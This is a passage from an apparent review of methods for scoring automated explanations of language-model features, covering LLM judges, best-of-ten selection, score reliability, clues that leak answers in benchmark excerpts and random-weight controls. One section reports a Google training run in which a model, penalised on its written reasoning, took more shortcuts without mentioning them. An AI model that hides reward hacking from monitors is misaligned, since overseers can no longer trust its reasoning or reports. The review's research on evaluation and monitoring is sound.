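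Chouman and colleagues argue that this reflects consistent differences in strictness, because experts gave lower ratings than beginners. They also argue that people were within one point of each other 75.7% of the time. But ratings that cluster near the top of a scale are usually within a point of each other. People who gave a 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%, would be within a point 82.5% of the time. A kinder interpretation is that the explanations were all about equally good, so there were few differences in quality for raters to agree on. In either case, the study gives no reason to think a judge that matched these people's ratings would be measuring faithfulness.

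A test outside interpretability suggests that language-model judges agree with people more about coherence than about faithfulness. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models interpret remarks from interviews with maths teachers, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the interpretations. Trained people rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Claude's coherence ratings matched the human ratings best. Its faithfulness and correctness ratings diverged from them, especially when a good interpretation went beyond the literal words.

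"Faithfulness" in that study means staying close to the interview, so the judge had all the relevant evidence, yet it still assessed faithfulness less well than coherence. Han and colleagues conclude that such judges are better at ruling out weak models than at replacing human judgment. Because the study compared only five models, even its finding about coherence is tentative.

### Length, fluency and confidence

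To show that judges reward how an explanation sounds, researchers need to change the sound and keep the content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, do this for judges that compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of system. They call a judge cue-invariant if its verdict depends only on the texts X and not on an irrelevant cue C:

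Pr(verdict | X, C) = Pr(verdict | X)

Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the same two summaries with no labels, with correct labels for which system wrote which, with the labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. Because the summaries stayed the same, a verdict that changed with the labels was caused by them. Labels and badges substantially affected both the verdicts and the judges' stated reasons. Cues of length and confidence also changed verdicts between identical summaries.

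They cite earlier work with similar findings, in which judges favoured longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and eloquent answers over more accurate ones. In one study, judges marked down expressions of uncertainty, but people did not. This bias could be especially harmful for explanations of models, because a judge might prefer a false explanation that is short, tidy and certain to an accurate one with caveats. Accurate explanations often need caveats, for example that a feature responds to several unrelated things, or that a second route also contributed to the answer.

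These experiments concern summaries and ordinary answers, so we are inferring that the same biases affect ratings of explanations. Researchers could easily test this by rewriting each explanation to be longer, more confident or more hesitant without changing its claims, and measuring how much the ratings change. They could compare that with the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. If confident wording raises the rating by more than a false claim lowers it, the ratings mostly reflect presentation. Researchers who know which claims are true can run this test without access to the explained model's internals.

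Passing such a test would not make a judge valid. One that gave every explanation a 7 would be perfectly cue-invariant.

### Choosing the best of ten

A weak relation between ratings and faithfulness matters more once people use the ratings to choose explanations. Suppose an explainer writes ten explanations of the same feature and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of r with faithfulness, the expected gain in faithfulness is r times that:

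expected gain in faithfulness = r × 1.54

At r = 0.3, the chosen explanation is on average 0.46 standard deviations more faithful than a typical one, but its score overstates this improvement more than threefold. Nearly a third of the explanations chosen this way would still be less faithful than the average candidate.

| Number of candidates | Gain in score | Gain in faithfulness, r = 0.3 | Gain in faithfulness, r = 0.7 |
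|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |

The same calculation applies to anything else the score correlates with. If its correlation with plausibility is 0.9, choosing the best of ten explanations raises plausibility by 1.39 standard deviations, three times as much as it raises faithfulness. The selected explanations are therefore somewhat more faithful but much more plausible, so readers who judge them by plausibility will trust them too much.

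The calculation assumes that the ten candidates are independent, but explanations from one explainer are often near-copies of each other, which shrinks both gains. It also assumes that the correlation holds among explanations of the same feature. A correlation that comes only from differences in clarity between features would not help to choose among the ten.

The relation between ratings and faithfulness also has to be linear up to the highest ratings, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose that 5% of candidates are false but extremely persuasive, and that the judge always rates them highest. A set of ten candidates has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 100 has a 99% chance, so generating more candidates makes the chosen explanation worse. An ordinary validation study could easily miss this problem because ratings and faithfulness can still be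 correlated overall. If their correlation is 0.7 among the other 95%, and the persuasive candidates are three standard deviations above average in rating and one below in faithfulness, the overall correlation is about 0.45.

A better validation would repeat the selection. Researchers would choose the highest-rated of ten explanations for each feature, then test whether the chosen explanations fit the model better than explanations chosen at random.

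### Training explainers on a score

Training an explainer to score well goes further than selecting explanations by score, because the explainer learns to produce whatever scores well. In an early example, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research group Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with the fine-tuned explainer that wrote them. They reported that the descriptions were similar in quality to a human expert's "on automated metrics", but a fine-tuned explainer can match an expert on a metric without matching the expert on qualities the metric doesn't measure. Puri and colleagues' later finding about purity shows that this can happen. It concerned explanations of Llama 3.1 8B neurons by an explainer trained to do well on simulation.

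*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer using feature activations measured in the model being explained, instead of a judge's ratings. The explainer first learns from existing explanations on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. It then writes six candidate explanations for each new feature. A language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four. The explainer then trains on pairs of candidates to prefer the higher-scoring one, and the process repeats.

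A judge would probably accept many of the explanations this method rejects. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature, written by GPT-5, was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" It is clear and specific, but text written to fit it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's version mentioned film titles containing the word "Hates", and text written to fit that explanation produced an activation of 12.44, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded.

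The improvement varied by test. On 300 unseen features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer beat Neuronpedia's default explanations by 24.5 percentage points at producing texts that strongly activate the feature. That test closely resembles the training score, although He and colleagues used different prompts for it. The lead was 19.0 points on an easier test, which measures only whether matching texts activate the feature more than unrelated ones. On a test of the feature's effect on the model's output, the lead was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.7. The gains aren't strictly comparable because the tests have different chance levels, but we would expect this pattern if training brings the largest gains on what it rewards.

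He et al. found a more direct sign of the problem when they varied the number of candidates in another model, Gemma 2 9B. As the number rose from two to six to ten, the explanations became better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. He et al. call this a trade-off between maximising activation and preserving the feature's broader meaning. This was one experiment on one layer, and the changes were fairly small.

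The scoring method could cause such narrowing. Only the strongest of the four texts counts, so an explanation isn't penalized for leaving out part of what activates a feature. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "*stop* after *don't*" could receive the full score.

Even so, the training seems to have made the explanations more accurate about activation, rather than only teaching the explainer to exploit the score. Three people used the explanations to decide which of two similar texts activated a feature. On average, they were right on 43.67 of 50 features with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.67 with Claude's, and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's defaults. The right answers came from recorded activations, so the people weren't rating how good the explanations sounded.

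A reward that depends only on text offers less protection. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

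An explainer trained to get high ratings from a judge that reads only text is in a similar position. It can raise its rating by describing the model more accurately or by leaving out whatever lowers the rating, and the rating doesn't show which it did. Google's result concerns a model's reasoning about its own task, not explanations of features, so it shows that the risk exists but not how large it would be for an explainer.

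### Calibrating judges and giving them evidence

Defenders of judges can reply that these faults are fixable. If a judge is too generous or misses too much, researchers can measure its errors on a labelled sample and correct for them. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard correction is

true share = (share judged "yes" − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For gpt-oss-20b in Zaman and Srivastava's sample, the hit rate was 31% and the false-alarm rate 11%. The correction turns the 14% of chains that the model judged "yes" into the 16% that people found, but this match is guaranteed because the rates came from the same sample. The correction would be fragile on new data. If the judge answered "yes" to 20% of another set, the estimate would jump to 45%. The hit rate also comes from only 16 chains, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 56%. A better judge and a larger labelled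 sample would make the correction much more useful.

Calibration can correct a judge's average rating, however, but it cannot add information that the judge lacked. Subtracting 0.71 from each of Claude's faithfulness ratings would bring its average into line with people's, but it would not change how the explanations rank or which of ten is chosen as the best. Calibrating against human ratings would also make a judge better at predicting what people find convincing. To calibrate it for faithfulness, researchers need some explanations whose faithfulness they have established in another way.

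Giving the judge evidence is the stronger reply because it addresses the basic obstacle. The five judges that agreed with Bhatia and colleagues' score had no measurements from inside the model, so their ratings don't show what better-informed judges could do. But evidence helps only if the judge bases its rating on it. To encourage this, Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge first write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. The judge can't edit these notes later and must base its scores and final ranking on them alone. They report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to irrelevant cues than having them reason through the same criteria without first committing to notes.

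Researchers could adapt the swapped labels to check whether a judge of explanations uses the measurements it is given. They would show it the same explanation twice, once with the real measurements and once with measurements from a different feature. A judge that relies on the measurements should rate the explanation much lower the second time. If the rating hardly changes, the judge is responding to how the explanation sounds.

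## Scores that depend on the test procedure

Even a score calculated from recorded activations depends on choices unrelated to the explanation, such as which excerpts to test and which tokens to mark. If other reasonable choices would have given a different score, the score is unreliable. If the choices give away the answers, a scorer can do well without reading the explanation. Researchers can check for both problems before they collect any ratings.

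### Repeating the same score

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers vary the procedure. They scored features from SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
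- the random draw of ten excerpts from the 100 that activate the feature most (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). In general terms, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here that is

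ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features comes from lasting differences in their scores, while the variance within features comes from changes when researchers score the same feature again. If the lasting differences and the random error from rescoring each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues count an ICC below 0.5 as poor and an ICC of 0.75 or more as good.

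| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Simulation and detection scores were reliable when only the wording changed, and detection scores were also reliable when the explainer changed. No score was reliable across corpora or draws, and fuzzing scores had poor reliability under every change.

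Low reliability across corpora may partly reflect real differences between them, since a feature that responds to code should score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Differences between corpora also can't explain the low reliability across the five random draws, which all came from the same corpus.

The effect can be large, as one Pythia feature shows. In all five draws, the explainer described it as algebraic equations and similar expressions, in nearly the same words. Its detection score was 0.650 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Comparing the explanations would not have revealed this variation. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, in general, explanations stayed similar across draws even when the scores did not.

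### Why the figures are so low

A low ICC can mean that a feature's scores change a lot or that features hardly differ from one another. Detection scores across draws have a low ICC for the second reason. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws, and within each draw the features had a standard deviation of only about 0.056. With an ICC of 0.178, the differences between features that persist across draws have a standard deviation of about 0.024. The test uses ten active and ten inactive excerpts per feature, so one more correct answer raises a feature's score by 0.05, about twice that standard deviation. More excerpts per feature would probably help.

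Fuzzing has a different problem, which is that the scorer barely beat guessing. Its average was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores this close to chance contain little signal to measure reliably. The language-model scorers in Neuronpedia's stored runs average 0.838 on fuzzing, so the poor reliability here may be specific to this version of the test.

The simulation figures need the most caution. They come from the prompt that asks for one number per text, so they may not carry over to standard simulation. The averages also moved strangely from draw to draw:

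| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The average scores differ widely between draws, and in the same way on two unrelated models, Pythia (239 features) and Apertus (159 features). Something common to all the features in a draw probably caused this, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of excerpts. If the program had chosen excerpts independently for each feature, chance differences would mostly have cancelled out in averages over so many features.

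This affects the ICC because, for draws, van der Ben and colleagues used a version that treats all such shifts as random error. Liljequist and colleagues warn that this version is misleading when repeated measurements differ systematically, and recommend also reporting a "consistency" version, which ignores shifts that affect every subject equally. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the consistency ICC for simulation is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shifts therefore explain the negative published values, but simulation is still unreliable even when they are ignored.

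### SAE designs and top-ranked features

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the procedure and how much from the choice among three designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard). The procedure accounted for more of the variation than the design did for every score on both models, Pythia and Apertus. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% and the design for 2%, though their main text gives 59% and under 7%. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

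Random error in the scores of single features mostly cancels out in an average over many features, so these shares don't by themselves make a comparison of averages unreliable. Their detection results on Apertus show more directly that such a comparison can mislead. When they compared designs, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 and the other two averaged 0.619 and 0.618. When they compared explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.617 with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, possibly because the sample of features was different. The gap between the two averages for this SAE is as large as the gap between designs, and someone who compared the 0.617 from one experiment with the 0.619 from the other would have concluded that the designs were equally good.

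Scores for single features matter when researchers pick out the best-explained ones for further study. To test this use, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features, *A* and *B*, from each pair of draws. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Lift is J divided by the value expected if both lists were random. For simulation, the lift across draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, which is no better than chance. For detection, it was 2.09 and 0.99. With either method, two lists of ten typically shared fewer than one feature. Fuzzing did best, with two or three features in common. When only the wording of the explanation changed, two detection lists on Pythia shared about nine features.

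The detection result probably makes the ranking look less stable than it is. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05, so many features must tie near the top, and the choice of top ten depends partly on how the program breaks ties. A researcher who needs a shortlist could take every feature that scores above a threshold in several draws, instead of the top ten from one draw.

### The ceiling that reliability puts on validity

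Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls it a truism that reliability sets an upper limit on validity. The limit follows from dividing each score into a stable part, which would recur if researchers repeated the measurement, and random error. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance. Random error has no correlation with the truth, so only the stable part can contribute:

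r(score, truth) = r(stable part, truth) × √reliability

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between a score and the truth cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For detection across draws, this limit is √0.178, or about 0.42, on Pythia and √0.071, or about 0.27, on Apertus. A score reaches its limit only if its stable part measures the truth perfectly.

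Averaging over draws raises the limit. If *r* is the reliability of one draw, the reliability of an average over *k* draws is

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five draws, detection's 0.178 becomes 0.52 and the limit rises to 0.72. It would take 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The limit of 0.42 applies to what one score can show about a feature, not about the particular explanation that was scored. The explainer wrote a new explanation for each draw, and some were probably better than others. Measuring the reliability of a score for a given explanation would require keeping the explanation fixed and redrawing only the test excerpts.

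The formula also gives a minimum reliability for a score that correlates with ratings. Fuzzing correlated 0.69 with human ratings for Paulo and colleagues, so its reliability must be at least 0.69², or about 0.48. That is higher than any of van der Ben and colleagues' figures for fuzzing. Either Paulo and colleagues' procedure was more repeatable, or chance in the choice of excerpts affected both their scores and their ratings. Likewise, the correlation of 0.92 between Bhatia and colleagues' DST score and its judges' ratings implies a reliability of at least about 0.85. The DST score is therefore probably repeatable, and the doubts about it concern validity.

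### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation several times with one part of the procedure changed before interpreting any differences in scores. They suggest varying the random draw by default, because this takes the fewest resources and the draw often causes the most trouble. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of its top-ranked features is at least 2. They consider passing a minimum condition for comparing results across papers, not a guarantee of validity.

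The threshold for lift is lenient. With 239 features and lists of ten, two lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average. Detection on Pythia passes this part of the check with a lift of 2.09, although its lists are almost entirely different. Anyone studying the top-ranked features should check how many features two lists share, as well as the lift. An ICC of 0.5 is also modest, since it limits the correlation with the truth to 0.71.

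They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Their own evidence comes from a single scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 features per condition, and they do not claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or designs.

A score can pass the stability check without measuring anything about the explanation. Chen points out that if a clue to the right answer is present under every setting, it adds no variation, so changing the settings cannot reveal it.

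### Answers that the marks give away

Chen looked for such clues in late 2026, by scoring public test sets with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the text. The main test used fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that do not, and the scorer has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The software places the marks as follows:

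1. In an active excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that excerpt.
2. It counts all the active tokens in the active excerpts, including weak ones, and rounds their average number per excerpt up to a whole number, *n*.
3. It puts *n* marks on each inactive excerpt, at positions from a random-number generator that it resets to the same seed every time.

Weakly active tokens add to *n* but get no marks, and *n* is rounded up. Inactive excerpts therefore tend to have more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active ones. The reset also puts the marks in the same places in every inactive excerpt of a run.

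In the run for feature 24047, every active excerpt has one mark and every inactive excerpt has two. For example, suppose an active excerpt has an activation of 10 on its ninth token, 2 on its tenth and 0 elsewhere. The threshold is 3, so only the ninth token gets a mark. If the active excerpts have 1.4 active tokens on average, *n* is 2, so each inactive excerpt gets two marks. The rule "answer yes unless the excerpt has exactly *n* marks" ignores the explanation, yet it accepts all 20 active excerpts and rejects all five inactive ones, giving a balanced accuracy of ½ × (20/20 + 5/5) = 1.

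Across 1,001 stored runs, this rule had an average balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model scorers averaged 0.838 on the same runs.

The rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen supplies it with *n*, which the software calculates from the activations. Chen therefore tried a version that uses only the marks in the run and answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most-marked excerpt in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen had found this version after seeing the data, so Chen fixed the rule and the analysis before running a second test on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. In a much smaller set of 27 runs on Gemma 2 2B, this version's lead over the language models could be due to chance.

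Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. The reconstruction is probably right, since the software reproduced the order of the excerpts in all 2,030 stored runs that Chen checked. But nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm exactly which version of the software it ran.

The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software, delphi, has a similar flaw. It always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive excerpt, but rarely does so in an active one. Answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scored 0.978 on excerpts that Chen built by the same method. The detection test in SAEBench shows excerpts without marks, so rules that rely on marks can't work there.

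### Centred windows and the order of sequences

Neuronpedia's active excerpts for this SAE are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the most active token is in the middle. In 91.3% of them, the activation peaks on the ninth token. A prediction of 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others, whatever the text, has an average simulation score of 0.732. Chen derives the score of such a prediction exactly:

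r = (μ_c − μ_o) × √[π(1 − π)] / σ

Here μ_c is the average activation of the central tokens, μ_o is that of all other tokens, π is the share of tokens that are central, and σ is the standard deviation of all activations. With π = 1/17, μ_c = 8, μ_o = 0.2 and σ = 2.5, the score is about 0.73. None of these quantities depends on the explanation.

The centring also affects fuzzing, because the most active token always gets a mark. A rule scored 0.979 on the stored GPT-2 runs by answering "yes" if the ninth token had a mark. Part of that score comes from the fixed positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. With random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance.

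OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL gives away something else. Because the score pools strongly activating and random sequences, a scorer gets credit both for telling sequences apart and for telling tokens apart within a sequence. A small invented example separates the two:

| | First sequence | Second sequence | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Right average for each sequence | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
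| Right token | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The prediction in the second row contains no information about which token matters, but it still scores 0.38. All of that is between-sequence credit. Chen shows that no prediction that gives every token in a sequence the same value can do better than the true averages, which score

η = √(variation between sequence averages / total variation)

In the example, η is √(8/56), or 0.38. On OpenAI's neurons, it is the 0.288 that beat GPT-4's 0.160.

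The order of OpenAI's files reveals much of the same information as the true averages, because the five most strongly activating sequences come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see this order.

An explanation that correctly identifies the kind of text that activates a neuron deserves credit for it, so between-sequence credit isn't a flaw in itself.

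### Whether scorers use these clues

A language-model scorer could still rely on the explanation even though the marks alone reveal which excerpts are active. To test this, Chen gave each inactive excerpt the pattern of marks from one of the active excerpts, so the marks no longer distinguished the two groups. Scores fell from 0.969 to 0.499 for the rule that counts marks and from 0.979 to 0.494 for the ninth-token rule, both chance level.

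Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced about half of the stored runs, scored 0.861 before the change. The change moved its score by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). So almost none of Llama's score came from the marks, which is good evidence that the count rule's success doesn't discredit Llama's scores.

Gemini 2.0 Flash produced nearly all the other runs, and the evidence about it is less reassuring. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark than when it had one. The excerpts without that mark may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same excerpts fell by only about 4 points, which could be chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks. Google has retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not run it on the corrected excerpts. Gemma 3 27B, which Chen used instead, scored 0.028 higher after the correction, but the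 program could not use a quarter of its replies because of their format.

A scorer trained on such data is more likely to pick up the clues. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts to predict which tokens are active. It scored 0.526 on new features when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. On excerpts cut at random places, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193. Anyone who trains a cheap scorer to replace an expensive one should therefore test it on excerpts without these clues.

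### Real and shuffled explanations

Chen built a new test set for 49 of the GPT-2 features to find out whether a scorer can do well without the clues. Its excerpts are 64 tokens of web text, with the most active token at a random position. Predicting activity at the centre now scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, which Chen picked after seeing the results, scored 0.015.

The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each feature receives another feature's explanation. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Telling tokens apart within a sequence contributed 0.285 of the 0.331, and differences between sequences contributed 0.045.

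Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models clearly used the content of the explanations, so the result does not depend on one commercial product, although the size of the score depends on which model is used.

The shuffled control is easy to pass because another feature's explanation is usually unrelated. Passing it shows that the scorer uses the explanation, but not that it would detect a subtler mistake, such as the explanation "the word *stop*" for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Researchers could make the control harder by swapping explanations between similar features.

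### Levels and rankings

Jev is the commercial model that scored higher on Neuronpedia's ready-made excerpts than on ordinary text, and it would be natural to blame the centring. Chen checked by rebuilding the excerpts for 43 features in four ways:

| Position of the most active token | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Excerpt length made most of the difference to the scores. Centring the excerpts did not support the objection, since Jev's scores were slightly lower on centred excerpts. Because length affects scores, a score from short excerpts is not comparable with one from long excerpts, even if both sets are free of clues.

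Chen also did not find that the clues put features in the wrong order. Before running the test, Chen decided to count it as harm if Jev's scores on the centred excerpts correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new excerpts. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the new excerpts, so the test did not find harm. The correlation with the centre rule is still substantial. It may mean that Jev's scores partly depend on how the excerpts were cut, or that features with one sharp peak are easier for both Jev and the rule.

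The test might have missed a real problem. When Chen added a position clue to the excerpts of half the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The clue raised scores but hardly changed their order, so there may have been little harm to detect. Nobody has shown whether the published rankings are right or wrong.

Chen could directly recheck one comparison between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a large SAE on Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for a smaller one. Removing the clues from the marks changed Llama's gap between the two by 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.015, so the marks do not explain a difference of 0.03. But Llama did not reproduce the published order. It scored the larger SAE slightly lower both before and after the correction, by margins that could be due to chance.

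### Four checks before trusting a score

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if

score with real explanation > best explanation-free rule ≥ score with shuffled explanation

An explanation-free rule uses only features of how the researchers built the test, such as the positions and number of the marks. On the new excerpts, Jev meets the condition, with 0.331 > 0.015 ≥ 0.013. The stored fuzzing runs fail it, because 0.838 is below 0.969. A run can fail even if the scorer did not use these clues, as Llama's results on the corrected marks show. But the score alone cannot rule out that it did, so someone has to remove the clues and run the test again.

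The condition depends on which rules the researchers think of trying. Chen discovered some of the best ones only after looking at the data, and a test set may contain clues that nobody has noticed. Chen recommends four checks for benchmarks:

1. **Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.** This is cheap, because the rules do not need a language model.
2. **Cut excerpts at random places.** Researchers who recompute activations should also keep the special marker that opens each text. Without it, Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was included.
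3. **Give inactive excerpts the same patterns of marks as active ones.** Every rule that uses only the marks then falls to chance level on average.
4. **Report the within-sequence part of a simulation score separately.** On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160, but only about 0.010 of that lead came from telling tokens apart within sequences.

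## Scores from random models and random features

Even a test without such clues can give high scores to the features of a model that has learned nothing. Researchers check for this by replacing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones and repeating the whole procedure. If a high score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned, scores should be lower for the randomized model.

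### Saliency maps and random weights

The control comes from research on image models, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised trained networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

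They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces very similar pictures. A map like this can't help debug a model, because it would look much the same for a different one.

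Later work showed that the test itself can mislead. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can pass just by being noisy. One common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant, usually small. If the maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that produces random noise would therefore seem highly sensitive to the model's weights.

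A faithful method can also fail the randomisation test. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank even after someone randomises the later layers. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the model's answer, guided backpropagation did better than gradient methods that had scored higher on the randomisation test.

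Test results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how researchers randomise the weights. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they object to using the randomisation test alone to rank methods.

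If a saliency map stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, it can't depend on what the model learned. An unchanged average feature score doesn't rule out that dependence, because researchers train a new SAE on the random model and write new explanations for its features. The average can stay the same even if every explanation changes, and each explanation may be true of its own model.

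### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and five variants of each. For every variant, they trained SAEs at several depths and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and did the fuzzing test. The scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

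Heap and colleagues show the average scores only in plots, but they list the results for 16 features from each variant of the largest model. The table gives the averages for each set of 16. An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model.

| Variant | Difference from the trained model | Fuzzing | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | None | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Random weights except for the vectors that represent tokens | 0.87 | 0.12 |
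| Random weights throughout | Random embeddings as well | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Before training | The weights Pythia started with | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Noise-fed | Trained weights, but fresh noise in place of each token's embedding | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With 16 features per variant, the differences between the first four fuzzing averages could easily be due to chance. The scores also overlap in the plots for the full samples. Detection scores were similar for trained and random models too. Heap and colleagues tried training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two models, and it made little difference.

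The scorer did not beat chance on the noise-fed variant, which shows that the method doesn't always give high scores. In this variant, a token's vector changes every time the token appears, so the scorer can't predict from the text which features will be active. The result also helps to rule out the possibility that the scorer relied on clues in the placement of marks, because those clues would probably have let it beat chance here too.

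The scores of trained and random models overlap less when the models are small. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model in 2023. They also cite work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. So the failure isn't universal, but success on a small model may not carry over to a large language model.

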